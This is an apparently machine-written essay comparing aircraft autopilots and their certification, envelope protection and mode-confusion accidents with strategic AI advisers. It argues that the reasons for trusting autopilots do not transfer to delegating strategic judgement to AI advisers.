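# Autopilots, Handback to Pilots and the Case for Delegating to AI Advisers

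## What an autopilot does and what an AI adviser does

An autopilot steers an aircraft towards targets the crew has set, such as a height, a heading or a route. Airline crews leave most of a normal flight to it and to the other automation around it. A strategic AI adviser analyses a situation and recommends what a government, army or company should do. It might advise a government on whether to answer a rival's troop movements with sanctions, or a company on whether to buy a competitor. Passengers already trust their lives to cockpit automation. To judge whether a minister who only asks an AI for advice is doing something milder, we need to compare what the two systems do.

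### The feedback loop

An autopilot works by feedback. It takes a target, measures where the aircraft is, computes the gap between the two (which engineers call the error) and moves the controls to shrink it. It repeats this loop for as long as it is on.

Holding a height is the standard example. In the FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter that the US Federal Aviation Administration wrote for pilots of mostly small aircraft, this function goes by the name of altitude mode. When the pilot presses the button, the air pressure outside at that moment becomes the target, because altimeters infer height from pressure. Suppose that this corresponds to 5,000 feet, and a rising current of air then lifts the aircraft to 5,040. In the simplest possible design, the autopilot changes the pitch (the angle of the nose above or below the horizon) in proportion to the error:

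change in pitch = K × (target height − measured height)

K is a constant that the designers choose. With an invented value of 0.02 degrees per foot, an error of −40 feet brings the nose down by 0.8 degrees. At 5,020 feet the command has halved, and at 5,000 it is zero. Because an aircraft takes time to respond, it can overshoot the target altitude and oscillate around it under such a simple rule, so designers usually add a term that works against the rate of climb or descent. Electromechanical devices called servos move the control surfaces. Most autopilots also adjust the trim, the setting that holds the nose in place without steady pressure on the controls. If a pilot pushes or pulls on the controls while altitude mode is on, the system trims in the opposite direction. The FAA warns pilots not to "help" the autopilot like this, because doing so has sometimes run the trim to its limit and,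 in more than a few cases, ended in a crash.

A simple autopilot controls only height, and it does not check whether the target it is given is a good one. If a pilot levels off after a descent and forgets to restore cruising power, the autopilot keeps raising the nose to hold the height as the plane slows, until the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift and stalls. The same happens if the pilot sets a faster climb than the engine can sustain. According to the handbook's caption for altitude mode, the autopilot will maintain the height "until fuel starvation".

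Height-hold is only one layer of an aircraft's automation. The flight management computer is the top layer. The crew enters a route into it as a series of waypoints, and when the aircraft reaches one, the computer moves on to the next. Below it, the flight director combines the targets with sensor data, works out the pitch and roll needed to meet them, and displays the result as bars on the pilot's main instrument, without moving the controls. The autopilot, once engaged, follows the same cues through its servos. Autothrust does for engine power what the autopilot does for pitch and roll. Pitch can control height or airspeed but not both at once, so the pilot has to work the throttle in the many light aircraft that have no autothrust. *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA's guidance to airlines, points out that pilots select these features independently and in combinations that do not fit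 a simple scale from less automation to more.

### Who is flying

People set an autopilot's targets. An air traffic controller assigns an altitude, a pilot dials it in, and the autopilot flies to it. The crew also loads and accepts the route in the flight management computer.

At any moment, an airliner's two pilots have different jobs. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) defines the pilot flying as the one who controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring watches the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out any deviation from the intended path and intervenes if necessary. These roles stay the same when the autopilot is on, and the FAA describes the pilot flying as "always controlling the airplane whether autoflight systems are on or off". If the pilot flying needs to attend to something distracting, they should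 hand the role to the other pilot aloud, and the other pilot should accept it aloud. If the pilot flying fails to respond to two successive challenges, an airline's procedure may call for the pilot monitoring to announce "I have control" and take over.

The rule that the pilot is always in control is partly a convention, since a pilot whose hands are in their lap is not controlling much in the ordinary sense. The convention establishes who is responsible for the flightpath. The FAA cautions airlines that policies dealing only with the use of automation can shift that responsibility onto the machine, and it wants every pilot on the crew to be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand. If pilots lacked that ability, the rule would do little more than assign blame.

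### Four functions that a machine can take over

Comparing a device that moves control surfaces with one that writes recommendations is easier if the work is divided more finely than between "human" and "machine". *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides it into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. The scheme was meant to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Its premise was that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. The table applies the scheme to both systems, using an invented case of a government weighing sanctions for the adviser.

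| Function | Autopilot | Strategic AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads height, speed, heading and attitude from sensors | Searches and summarises reports, cables and data |
| Analysing it | Computes the gap between target and measurement | Estimates what the other government wants and how it would react |
| Selecting a decision | Picks the control movement that serves the crew's target | Compares the options and recommends one; ministers choose |
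| Carrying it out | Moves the control surfaces | Leaves this to officials, banks and customs officers |

Both systems do much of the gathering and analysing of information, but they differ in what they do next. When told to turn to a heading of 270 degrees, an autopilot works out whether to go left or right and picks a bank angle, usually 30 degrees or less. These small choices serve an aim that someone else chose, and the autopilot then carries them out. A strategic AI adviser operates no controls. It advises on what the aim should be, or on a choice of means so large, such as sanctions or a blockade, that the distinction between means and aims hardly matters.

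An autopilot cannot turn a flight to Lisbon into a flight to Madrid unless somebody enters Madrid, but an AI adviser can redirect a leader's decision without executing anything. Advice is therefore not necessarily milder than execution. A leader who reads the adviser's paper sees the options it listed and the evidence it selected, but not the option it dropped. The leader still makes the final decision, but much of the choosing may already be over. If the leader also tends to follow automated recommendations instead of checking them, which psychologists call automation bias, the approval can become a formality.

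Older scales obscure this. Endsley and Kiris (1995), as the US research organisation MITRE summarises them, put automation on five steps. On the step called decision support, the system suggests while the human decides and acts, and a strategic adviser belongs there, at least on paper. An autopilot has no natural place on the scale, because with an autopilot the human decides and the machine acts. The four functions can describe that arrangement. (They can also describe an AI system that sends out the orders as well as recommending them, which would automate the whole row. The comparison here is with advice alone.)

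Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whose 2020 design paper the STS Roundtable carries, objected that the scheme's four stages refine an older ten-level scale but keep its underlying message that full autonomy is the goal. He also objected, more broadly, that a single scale can only represent cases where more automation means less human control. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people operate complex systems, agreed with another researcher, Kaber, that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in practice. Both objections seem fair, but neither matters much here, because the table only records who does which part of the work. It cannot predict how a tired minister will treat a confident recommendation, which requires evidence from studies of people.

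### Who compares AI with the cockpit, and why

Most people who have drawn lessons for AI from aviation wanted to design better tools for office and professional work. Sellen and Horvitz wrote *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) at Microsoft, when "co-pilot" was becoming a common name for AI assistants. They liked the metaphor because it keeps a human as the pilot, who gives the directions, makes the critical decisions and bears the responsibility. They took four warnings from aviation and industrial control, building on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

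- People are poor at watching for rare events. In a classic study, even highly motivated subjects struggled to keep their attention on such a task for more than about half an hour.
- Someone who has been out of the loop takes over badly, because they have lost track of the situation.
- Skills decay when a machine does the work, including the skill of diagnosing what has gone wrong.
- Pilots have trusted automation too much, accepting its output blindly or failing to act because it gave no alert.

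Sellen and Horvitz's remedies include keeping people engaged in the work, showing how uncertain an output is, and considering whether the machine should monitor the human instead of the other way round. The name "co-pilot" is reassuring because it suggests a human colleague who is licensed and able to fly the same aircraft, but nearly all of the four warnings come from experience with automation. Sellen and Horvitz also acknowledge that putting a human in charge does not always produce a better result, and that the machine is more accurate on some predictive or diagnostic tasks. A large part of their case for human authority is that somebody has to be accountable.

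In *The Model Mastery Lifecycle*, Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024) argued that designers should not automatically make the AI the co-pilot. As a system improves at a task, such as driving, it may naturally become the one in charge, with the human as co-pilot. Where a model performs well and its users are experts, they can either let it act or oversee it and decide whether to accept its advice. Oversight by non-experts is less reliable, since they may be unable to tell good advice from bad. The disagreement is over whether authority should follow accountability or performance. Performance is a workable test in chess, where results show a machine's superiority. Chignell and colleagues concede that it is harder to apply in medical diagnosis, and it must be harder still for a decision about sanctions, which a government takes once, in circumstances that will not recur. They also noted in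 2024 that AI models had no equivalent of the licensing that doctors, lawyers and engineers go through.

*Flight Deck to Desktop*, an essay from the Open University Business School, advises managers on introducing generative AI into companies. It recommends naming a "Captain" for the last stretch of work between an AI draft and a finished product, publishing operating procedures, and staging failures every quarter by corrupting the input data or throttling the connection to the model, then timing how long the team takes to notice and recover. This advice is sensible and closer to airline practice than most corporate advice. But a fluent recommendation that is wrong may be harder to notice than a throttled connection, and a drill for that would need someone who already knows the right answer.

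### The argument to be tested

These writers mostly ask how to arrange work between people and AI. A prior question is what makes it reasonable to hand work over at all. For the autopilot, the usual answer is a *bounded operating regime*, which has three parts: an operating envelope, meaning stated conditions in which the system has been shown to be reliable; a reliable signal of the system's state and limits; and a handback, meaning a return of control to a person, that works in the time available. Even the modest autopilots in the FAA's handbook have a version of each. Regulators certify them for use only above a minimum height, many flight manuals discourage or forbid altitude hold in moderate or severe turbulence, a panel shows which functions are on, and the pilot must be ready to fly by hand. For large aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight guidance system* section requires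 quick-disconnect controls for the autopilot on both control wheels.

The parts depend on one another, since a tested limit is of little use unless the crew can tell when they have crossed it and can fly the aircraft once warned. The
manual, the display and the pilot supply the regime's limits, because an autopilot that holds its height into a stall has no information about them.

Delegating to an autopilot is defensible because it works within tested limits, shows what it is doing and can return control to a trained pilot. Nobody has established the conditions in which strategic AI advice is reliable, and an AI adviser gives no dependable sign when it is outside them. A leader who has come to rely on one may also be unable to resume making the judgement themselves before the decision is due. The trust that people reasonably place in autopilots therefore does not carry over to AI advisers,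 and delegating strategic judgement to them needs a different justification.

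## The operating envelope: limits on what cockpit automation may do

Engineers and regulators set an autopilot's operating envelope before any airline uses the autopilot. Aviation also uses "envelope" for the limits of the aircraft itself, and an aircraft can be well within those limits while outside the ones set for its autopilot.

### Limits on the aircraft and limits on the autopilot

The *flight envelope* is the range of speed, height, load and attitude in which an aircraft can fly safely. Even an aircraft with no computers has one, because any wing can stall and any structure fails under enough load. *Envelope protection* is flight-control software that stops or discourages the pilot from leaving this range, even when flying by hand. The autopilot's *operating envelope* is the set of conditions in which the crew may use the autopilot. An aircraft flying level at 200 feet may be well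 inside its flight envelope but is too low for the crew to use the autopilot.

An older rule in *Title 14* of the US federal regulations barred crews from using the autopilot en route below 500 feet above the terrain, or below twice the height the aircraft might lose in an autopilot malfunction, whichever was higher. If the flight manual gave that loss as 400 feet, the minimum was 800 feet. The formula was based on how far the aircraft could drop when the autopilot failed, with the same distance again as a margin, and not on how well the autopilot normally flew. The FAA's *Minimum Altitudes for Use of Autopilots* (2014) later amended the rule, partly to allow for more capable systems.

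The flight manual sets further limits for automatic landing. It gives the maximum headwind, crosswind and tailwind, and lists the equipment that must be working, such as the radio altimeters that measure height above the ground. The aircraft enforces only some of these limits. If a required sensor fails, the system typically warns the crew and disables automatic landing. But the autopilot will usually attempt the landing even if the crosswind is over the limit, so the crew has to know the limit, check the reported wind, and land by hand or go elsewhere if the wind is too strong.

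### What the certification rules require

A manufacturer choosing these limits has to satisfy a regulator that the aircraft meets a long list of airworthiness standards. Section 25.1329 of the US rules covers the flight guidance system, which according to the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) includes the autopilot, the flight director and automatic thrust control. Section 25.1309 covers the safety of nearly every system on board. The European counterparts are CS 25.1329 and CS 25.1309.

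Under *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329*, the flight guidance system may not produce hazardous loads on the aircraft or hazardous deviations from its path, whether it is working properly or malfunctioning. This applies in any flight condition "appropriate to its use", which ties the requirement to the operating envelope. The rule also assumes that the pilot starts to correct a malfunction within a reasonable time, so the standard for the system depends on a competent pilot.

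The same section requires a means of keeping the aircraft from straying too far outside its normal speed range while the system is on. A simple autopilot that holds altitude until the wing stalls would not meet that requirement. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) introduced the present standard and applied it to new designs and significant changes in existing ones.

Section 25.1309 works differently. It starts from the harm a failure could do and limits how often that failure may happen. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance on the rule, gives these classes:

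| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

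In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic one, a requirement that matters at least as much as the number. Designers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft survives.

### How engineers arrive at one in a billion

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all system failures together to cause at most one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Checking that total directly was impractical, so for convenience they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 different ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally, which gave one in a billion for each. The target applies to each type of failure, not to the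 aircraft as a whole. The FAA also says that its probability values are not goals for the accident rate, and that meeting them is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

No flight test could confirm a rate this low. If failures occur at random, on average once in a billion hours, the chance of seeing none in N hours is e^(−N/1,000,000,000), which falls to 5% when N reaches about 3 billion. Testers would therefore need about 3 billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than the target. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 300 years to fly that many hours.

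Engineers instead analyse the design, listing each function of the aircraft and working out what would follow if it stopped or misbehaved. They then trace the effects of each way a component can fail, and work back from each catastrophe to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Where a catastrophe needs several failures at once, they combine the probabilities of those failures.

Take an invented system with three computers, any one of which can keep the aircraft flying. Each fails about once in 10,000 hours, which is nowhere near good enough alone. If all three work at takeoff and fail independently, then for a one-hour flight:

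chance of losing all three = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹²

This is a thousand times better than the target. Now suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three computers together, such as a flaw in their shared power supply. That cause alone occurs at a rate of 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, so:

chance of losing all three ≈ 10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The system is now a million times worse than the first calculation suggested, and a thousand times worse than the target. A fourth computer on the same power supply would make almost no difference. To meet the target, the designers would have to reduce the shared cause from one failure in a hundred to one in 100,000.

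The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Its list of possible common causes includes fire, leaking fluids, lost power, maintenance errors and a sensor that feeds several systems. Analysts also check which components are installed next to each other, because one burst pipe could soak two otherwise separate computers.

The calculation also depends on the backups working at takeoff, but one may have failed earlier without anyone noticing. In one of the FAA's examples, the chance that such a hidden failure is already present is one in 1,000. The remaining protection must then fail no more than about once in a million hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹.

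Crew and software errors do not fit into these calculations. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the chance of crew error. If a warning is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, analysts may assume that the crew carries it out successfully, which in effect sets the chance of a wrong response at zero.

Unlike a random failure, a software mistake is present in every computer running the same program. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all their possible states. Manufacturers rely instead on what the FAA calls development assurance, a disciplined process of setting requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets them. The process is stricter where a malfunction would do more harm.

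The "one in a billion" failure rate is calculated rather than measured, and it holds only if the parts fail independently, the design is right and the crew responds as the analysts expect. The method still has a good record, and the FAA has kept the Concorde values because safety in service has been acceptable.

### Envelope protection at Airbus and Boeing

Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus has built fly-by-wire airliners, in which computers interpret the pilot's sidestick movements and move the control surfaces. The rules the computers follow are called a *control law*, and *normal law* applies when everything is working. *User Centered Design (VII)* (Xu, 2022) describes how, under normal law, the software keeps the bank angle below 67 degrees and the pitch between 15 degrees nose-down and 30 degrees nose-up. With the flaps retracted, it also keeps the load between +2.5 g and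 −1 g, where 1 g is the load in steady level flight. Other protections guard against excessive speed and too high an angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets close to the wing's maximum lift without stalling.

These protections need reliable data. After certain failures the aircraft drops to *alternate law*, as it did on Air France 447 when the measured airspeeds disagreed. The load limit stays, but most other protections go, and the software no longer prevents a stall. In *direct law*, the last step, the control surfaces follow the stick and no protection remains. This is sensible engineering, because a protection that acts on false data can be worse than none, but it is hard on the pilots, who lose the protection just when something else has gone wrong.

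Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, such as the 777, use what Xu calls soft protection, as opposed to Airbus's hard protection. The controls resist as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pushes harder can go past it. Boeing's controls also give pilots more physical feedback. The control column shakes when a stall is near, and the column and thrust levers move when the automation is flying, whereas on an Airbus they stay still.

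Supporters of hard limits argue that they let a frightened pilot pull as hard as possible without judging where the danger begins. Supporters of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and a pilot might have to overstress the aircraft to miss a mountain. According to Xu, the dispute has gone unresolved for many years. Both makers' aircraft have too few accidents to settle it.

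### Qantas 72: protection acting on false data

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. It had three units supplying air data, such as speed and angle of attack, to the flight-control computers. One of them began sending brief false values, or spikes. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them spurious. Two minutes later the computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A second, weaker command followed within three minutes. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian accident investigators' report, counted at least 119 people injured, 12 of them seriously.

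Two of the aircraft's three redundant units worked normally throughout, but the software had a weakness in how it compared them. It normally used the average of the first two angle-of-attack values. If either differed much from the other two, the software ignored the live data and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This handled almost any single spike, but not several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, since a new one could arrive just as the remembered value expired. The computers then reacted to a dangerous angle of attack that did not exist.

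The spikes probably arose when the faulty unit attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The investigators never established exactly why. They knew of only three times this type of unit had done it in more than 128 million hours of operation.

This accident was tolerable under the certification rules, which limit the probability of such accidents but don't rule them out. Although people hit the ceiling, the ATSB judged that the effect was hazardous rather than catastrophic, and that the flaw was very unlikely to have led to anything worse. This was the only such event in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁷.

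The development process is harder to defend, because peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests in the early 1990s all missed the flaw. But once the investigators found it, they could state the exact condition that triggered it. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm, and according to ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011), false data from any one of the three units cannot affect the new version.

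### The 737 MAX: one sensor and an uninformed crew

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. Boeing compensated for this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Unlike Airbus's protections, MCAS set no boundary on what the pilot could do. If the angle-of-attack reading was high while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

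The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a false reading from one was enough to make MCAS push the nose down. According to the FAA's review of the aircraft (2020), a pilot could counter the movement with an electric trim switch on the control wheel. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the false reading persisted. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so the commands could add up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

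The rule against catastrophic single failures did not block this design because it applies only to failures that the manufacturer has classed as catastrophic. Boeing had put unintended MCAS activation in a lower class because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. It then made that response less likely by leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a plan to downplay the system and Boeing's rejection of an indicator light for it. Another alert, meant to show that the two sensors disagreed, worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional display.

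The FAA also knew too little about how MCAS functioned to assess Boeing's work on it properly, according to an international panel of aviation authorities that examined the certification. The panel found undue pressure on Boeing employees doing certification work, too. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) summarised these findings.

Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but this was not enough to prevent a second crash four months later. The eventual redesign relied much less on the crew. MCAS now uses both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and stops while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. The alert for disagreeing sensors is standard on every aircraft. The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight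 should not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

Qantas 72 exposed a gap in a serious attempt at redundancy. The 737 MAX is more worrying because the rules already contained the principle that would have prevented the accidents, but it was not applied to MCAS because the system had been misclassified. An operating envelope can be trusted only if someone competent has checked the assumptions behind it, including those about the people who will use the system. Under FAA guidance from 2024, manufacturers that rely on crew action should verify that the warning appears, that crews will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond in time.

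### Accident rates by generation of aircraft

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides Western-built jets into four generations. Generation 3, from 1980, brought electronic displays and flight management computers. Generation 4, from 1988, brought fly-by-wire and envelope protection. The table gives average rates per million flights over the ten years to 2025.

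| Type of accident | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All fatal accidents | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Aircraft destroyed or beyond economic repair | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Fatal loss of control in flight | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Fatal collision with terrain under control | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The third row is the most relevant because envelope protection is meant to prevent loss of control. It accounts for more than half of the gap in fatal accidents, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Generation 4 aircraft have made about 293 million flights, perhaps half of them in the past decade. By the reasoning used above for flight tests, having no accidents of this kind in about 150 million flights makes a true rate above 0.02 per million unlikely, and generation 3's rate was three times that. The ten-year window leaves out Air France 447, which crashed in 2009, but Airbus still finds that the rate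 of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower in generation 4 over the whole history of both generations.

It is much less clear how much of this is due to envelope protection. The newer aircraft also differ in age and equipment, and probably in which airlines fly them and where. Airbus attributes part of the long decline in accidents to regulation, training and safety culture. It is also an interested party, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025.

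Two of Airbus's choices about how to count accidents also widen the gap in fatal accident rates between generations 3 and 4, but neither comes close to accounting for it. Airbus classes the 737 MAX as generation 3, so two crashes in which flight-control software pushed the nose down on false data count against the aircraft without envelope protection. If generation 3 flew about as much throughout the decade as it did in 2025, those crashes make up roughly a tenth of its fatal accident rate. Airbus also leaves out the Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would raise the generation 4 rate by less than 0.01.

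The figures also cannot show whether hard or soft limits work better, because generation 4 includes the Boeing 777 and 787 as well as the Airbus models. They are good evidence that loss of control is less common in aircraft with envelope protection, and fair evidence that the protection is one reason.

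## Modes, mode annunciation and mode confusion

A crew has to know what an autopilot is doing to keep it within its limits and to take over in time when it reaches them. That depends on the autopilot's *mode*, the setting that determines an automated system's goal and how it responds to a given input. In vertical speed mode, for example, an autopilot makes the aircraft climb or descend at a rate the pilot has chosen instead of holding a height. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, turning and height, according to Boeing research that Rosenkrans (2008) cites in *Autoflight Audit*.

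### What the mode display shows

*Mode annunciation* is the display that shows the crew which modes are active or armed. It usually consists of a few abbreviations at the top of the primary flight display, the screen that also shows attitude, speed and height. An active mode is controlling the aircraft now, while an armed mode will take over once a particular condition is met.

Suppose a crew is climbing to 10,000 feet in vertical speed mode. A typical display shows the active mode, "VS", in green and, below it, the armed mode, "ALTS" (altitude select), in white. As the aircraft approaches 10,000 feet, the armed mode becomes active and levels it off. Altitude hold then takes over, so the display has changed twice without any action by the pilots.

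The crew in this example expected both changes. Other mode changes come as a surprise, because the system also changes mode to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition, or when the aircraft cannot do what the active mode requires. In one pilot report that Rosenkrans quotes, a Boeing 737 was turning to an assigned heading when it hit the wake of another aircraft, and the flight director dropped out of the mode that was following the heading. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control intervened, when they were about 70 degrees off course. In another report, a first officer cleaning the control panel with a wet wipe knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold, and the aircraft climbed 250 feet before an alert sounded and the crew noticed.

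Careful crews have these lapses too. Rosenkrans also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed every change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path.

### Why crews lose track

*Mode confusion* occurs when a person is wrong about which mode is active. Many researchers also use the term when a pilot knows which mode is active but misunderstands what it does. The difference affects the remedy, since a brighter display might help a pilot who missed a mode change but not one who misunderstands what the mode does.

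Psychologists first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, where the same key does different things in different modes. The user has to press something to make an error, and usually sees the result at once. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that this account no longer fitted the cockpit. Flight automation can run for hours without input and change modes by itself, and the effect of a mistaken setting may not appear for a long time, so a pilot can err by doing nothing. Pilots need *mode awareness*, which includes knowing the automation's present state and anticipating what it will do next.

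Sarter and Woods traced the difficulty to pilots' faulty mental models of how the modes work and interact, and to opaque indications, which supply raw data and leave the pilot to work out what the aircraft will do. They blamed both on designers, who they said had created demands on pilots' knowledge and attention without providing the means to meet them.

The two causes can combine, as they seem to have done in the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude set earlier, this also activated open descent, a mode in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft holds its speed by descending. Sarter and Woods inferred that the pilot did not realise the aircraft was within 200 feet of the earlier altitude, expected no change of mode, and so had no particular reason to check the display. The crew discovered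 the problem ten seconds before impact. At least two other actions could have activated the same mode.

They also put 20 airline pilots through a simulated flight. During an aborted takeoff, 13 did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the engines, so they did not disconnect it. Some could describe the settings correctly afterwards, so they had the knowledge but failed to use it under pressure. Only four handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those followed the procedure without understanding why. Later, air traffic control told the pilots to leave approach mode quickly to avoid a collision. Fourteen believed they could use at least one method that was inappropriate and could have delayed them.

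### Air Inter 148: one number with two meanings

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg in cloud when it hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993) gives its rate of descent as 3,300 feet per minute. The published approach called for about 800 feet per minute.

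The crew had prepared for a different approach and changed plans late. When the captain briefed the new approach, he gave the descent angle as 3.3 degrees. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *Airbus A320-111*, pilots used the same knob to set either an angle or a vertical speed, and a button switched between the two. Both appeared in the same small window. In flight path angle mode, a descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3". In vertical speed mode, a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33".

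The rate of descent that an angle produces depends on the aircraft's speed over the ground:

descent rate = ground speed × tan(descent angle)

At 140 knots, a plausible approach speed for an A320, the aircraft travels about 14,180 feet over the ground per minute. The tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577, so the descent rate is about 820 feet per minute, close to the investigators' figure. The table compares the two settings at that speed. Its last row covers the descent from 5,000 feet, where the aircraft had levelled off, to 2,620 feet, where it struck the mountain.

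| | Flight path angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in the window | -3.3 | -33 |
| Descent rate | About 820 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |
| Descent angle | 3.3 degrees | About 13 degrees |
| Time to descend 2,380 feet | Nearly 3 minutes | About 43 seconds |

The descent lasted about 45 seconds. About 30 seconds in, the captain remarked that they needed to watch the descent, but both pilots had been concentrating on lining up with the runway. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which French rules did not yet require.

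In the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the commission of investigation could not identify any scenario with certainty, though many people treat the mix-up of modes as the established cause. The commission was almost sure that vertical speed mode was active, and it judged two explanations of the setting "quite probable", only the first of which is mode confusion in the strict sense. The crew may have believed they were in flight path angle mode, having forgotten to press the button or pressed the wrong one. Or the captain may have known that vertical speed mode was active and dialled in "33" from memory, because that was the number in the briefing.

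The commission thought an equipment fault "not very probable", though it could not rule one out. Eight months after the accident, the same kind of control unit on another A320 corrupted the value its crew had selected, the only such fault known in 1.4 million flight hours. Later accounts have tended to omit these doubts. Rosenkrans describes an FAA-funded website that presented the commission's hypothesis of a mistaken mode as a finding.

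Both probable explanations depend on a display that made two very different commands look alike. The display was nonetheless correct, since the name of the active mode appeared near the digits and the primary flight display also showed the mode and its target. European certification conditions for the A320 had required the aircraft to indicate the active mode and every mode the pilot had armed. After the accident, the window gained two more digits in vertical speed mode, so the same setting now appears as "-3300".

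### Nagoya and Asiana 214

At Nagoya on 26 April 1994, the crew of a China Airlines Airbus A300 noticed the mode but could not get out of it. The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered go-around mode, which adds power and raises the nose so that an aircraft can abandon a landing. The captain saw this and told him to disengage it. They tried to continue the landing, but the autopilot came on with go-around mode still active. As the first officer pushed the nose down, the autopilot trimmed the tail to raise it, much as a light aircraft's autopilot trims against a pilot who pushes or pulls on the controls while it is holding a height. When the crew gave up on landing, the trim and the added power pitched the aircraft up steeply and it stalled. The crash killed 264 people and prompted the FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*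 (1996), which named the conflict between the crew's actions and the autopilot's as a contributing factor.

An accidental activation of go-around mode also preceded the crash of Atlas Air Flight 3591, a cargo flight, in Texas in 2019. The first officer became disoriented and reacted to the activation by putting the aircraft into a steep descent, according to AVweb's *NTSB Cites Pilot Performance In Atlas Air Crash*. Unlike the Nagoya crew, who knew the mode had been activated and fought it, the first officer misread what the aircraft was doing.

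On 6 July 2013, Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high on its approach to San Francisco, and the pilot flying selected a mode that made it start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. With these settings, the autothrottle went into a mode called HOLD, which leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed, although the name could easily suggest that it does. The pilot expected the autothrottle to add power when the aircraft slowed down. It did not, and the aircraft hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three people died. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) lists the accident among those in which crews lost awareness of falling airspeed. It also uses HOLD as an example of a label that a pilot may read correctly without understanding that the autothrottle will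 no longer manage the speed.

A mode can also change because the other pilot changed it. NTSB (2014), the US accident investigators' summary of a UPS cargo crash at Birmingham, Alabama, in August 2013, describes how the captain briefed an approach in which the flight management computer would guide the descent. The captain then switched to vertical speed mode without telling the first officer, as the Flight Safety Foundation reported. This left the first officer monitoring a different descent from the one they had agreed on. Both pilots died. The unannounced change was only one factor in the crash. Fatigue played a major part, and the investigators gave the probable cause as continuing an unstable approach and failing to monitor altitude.

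### The eye-tracking study

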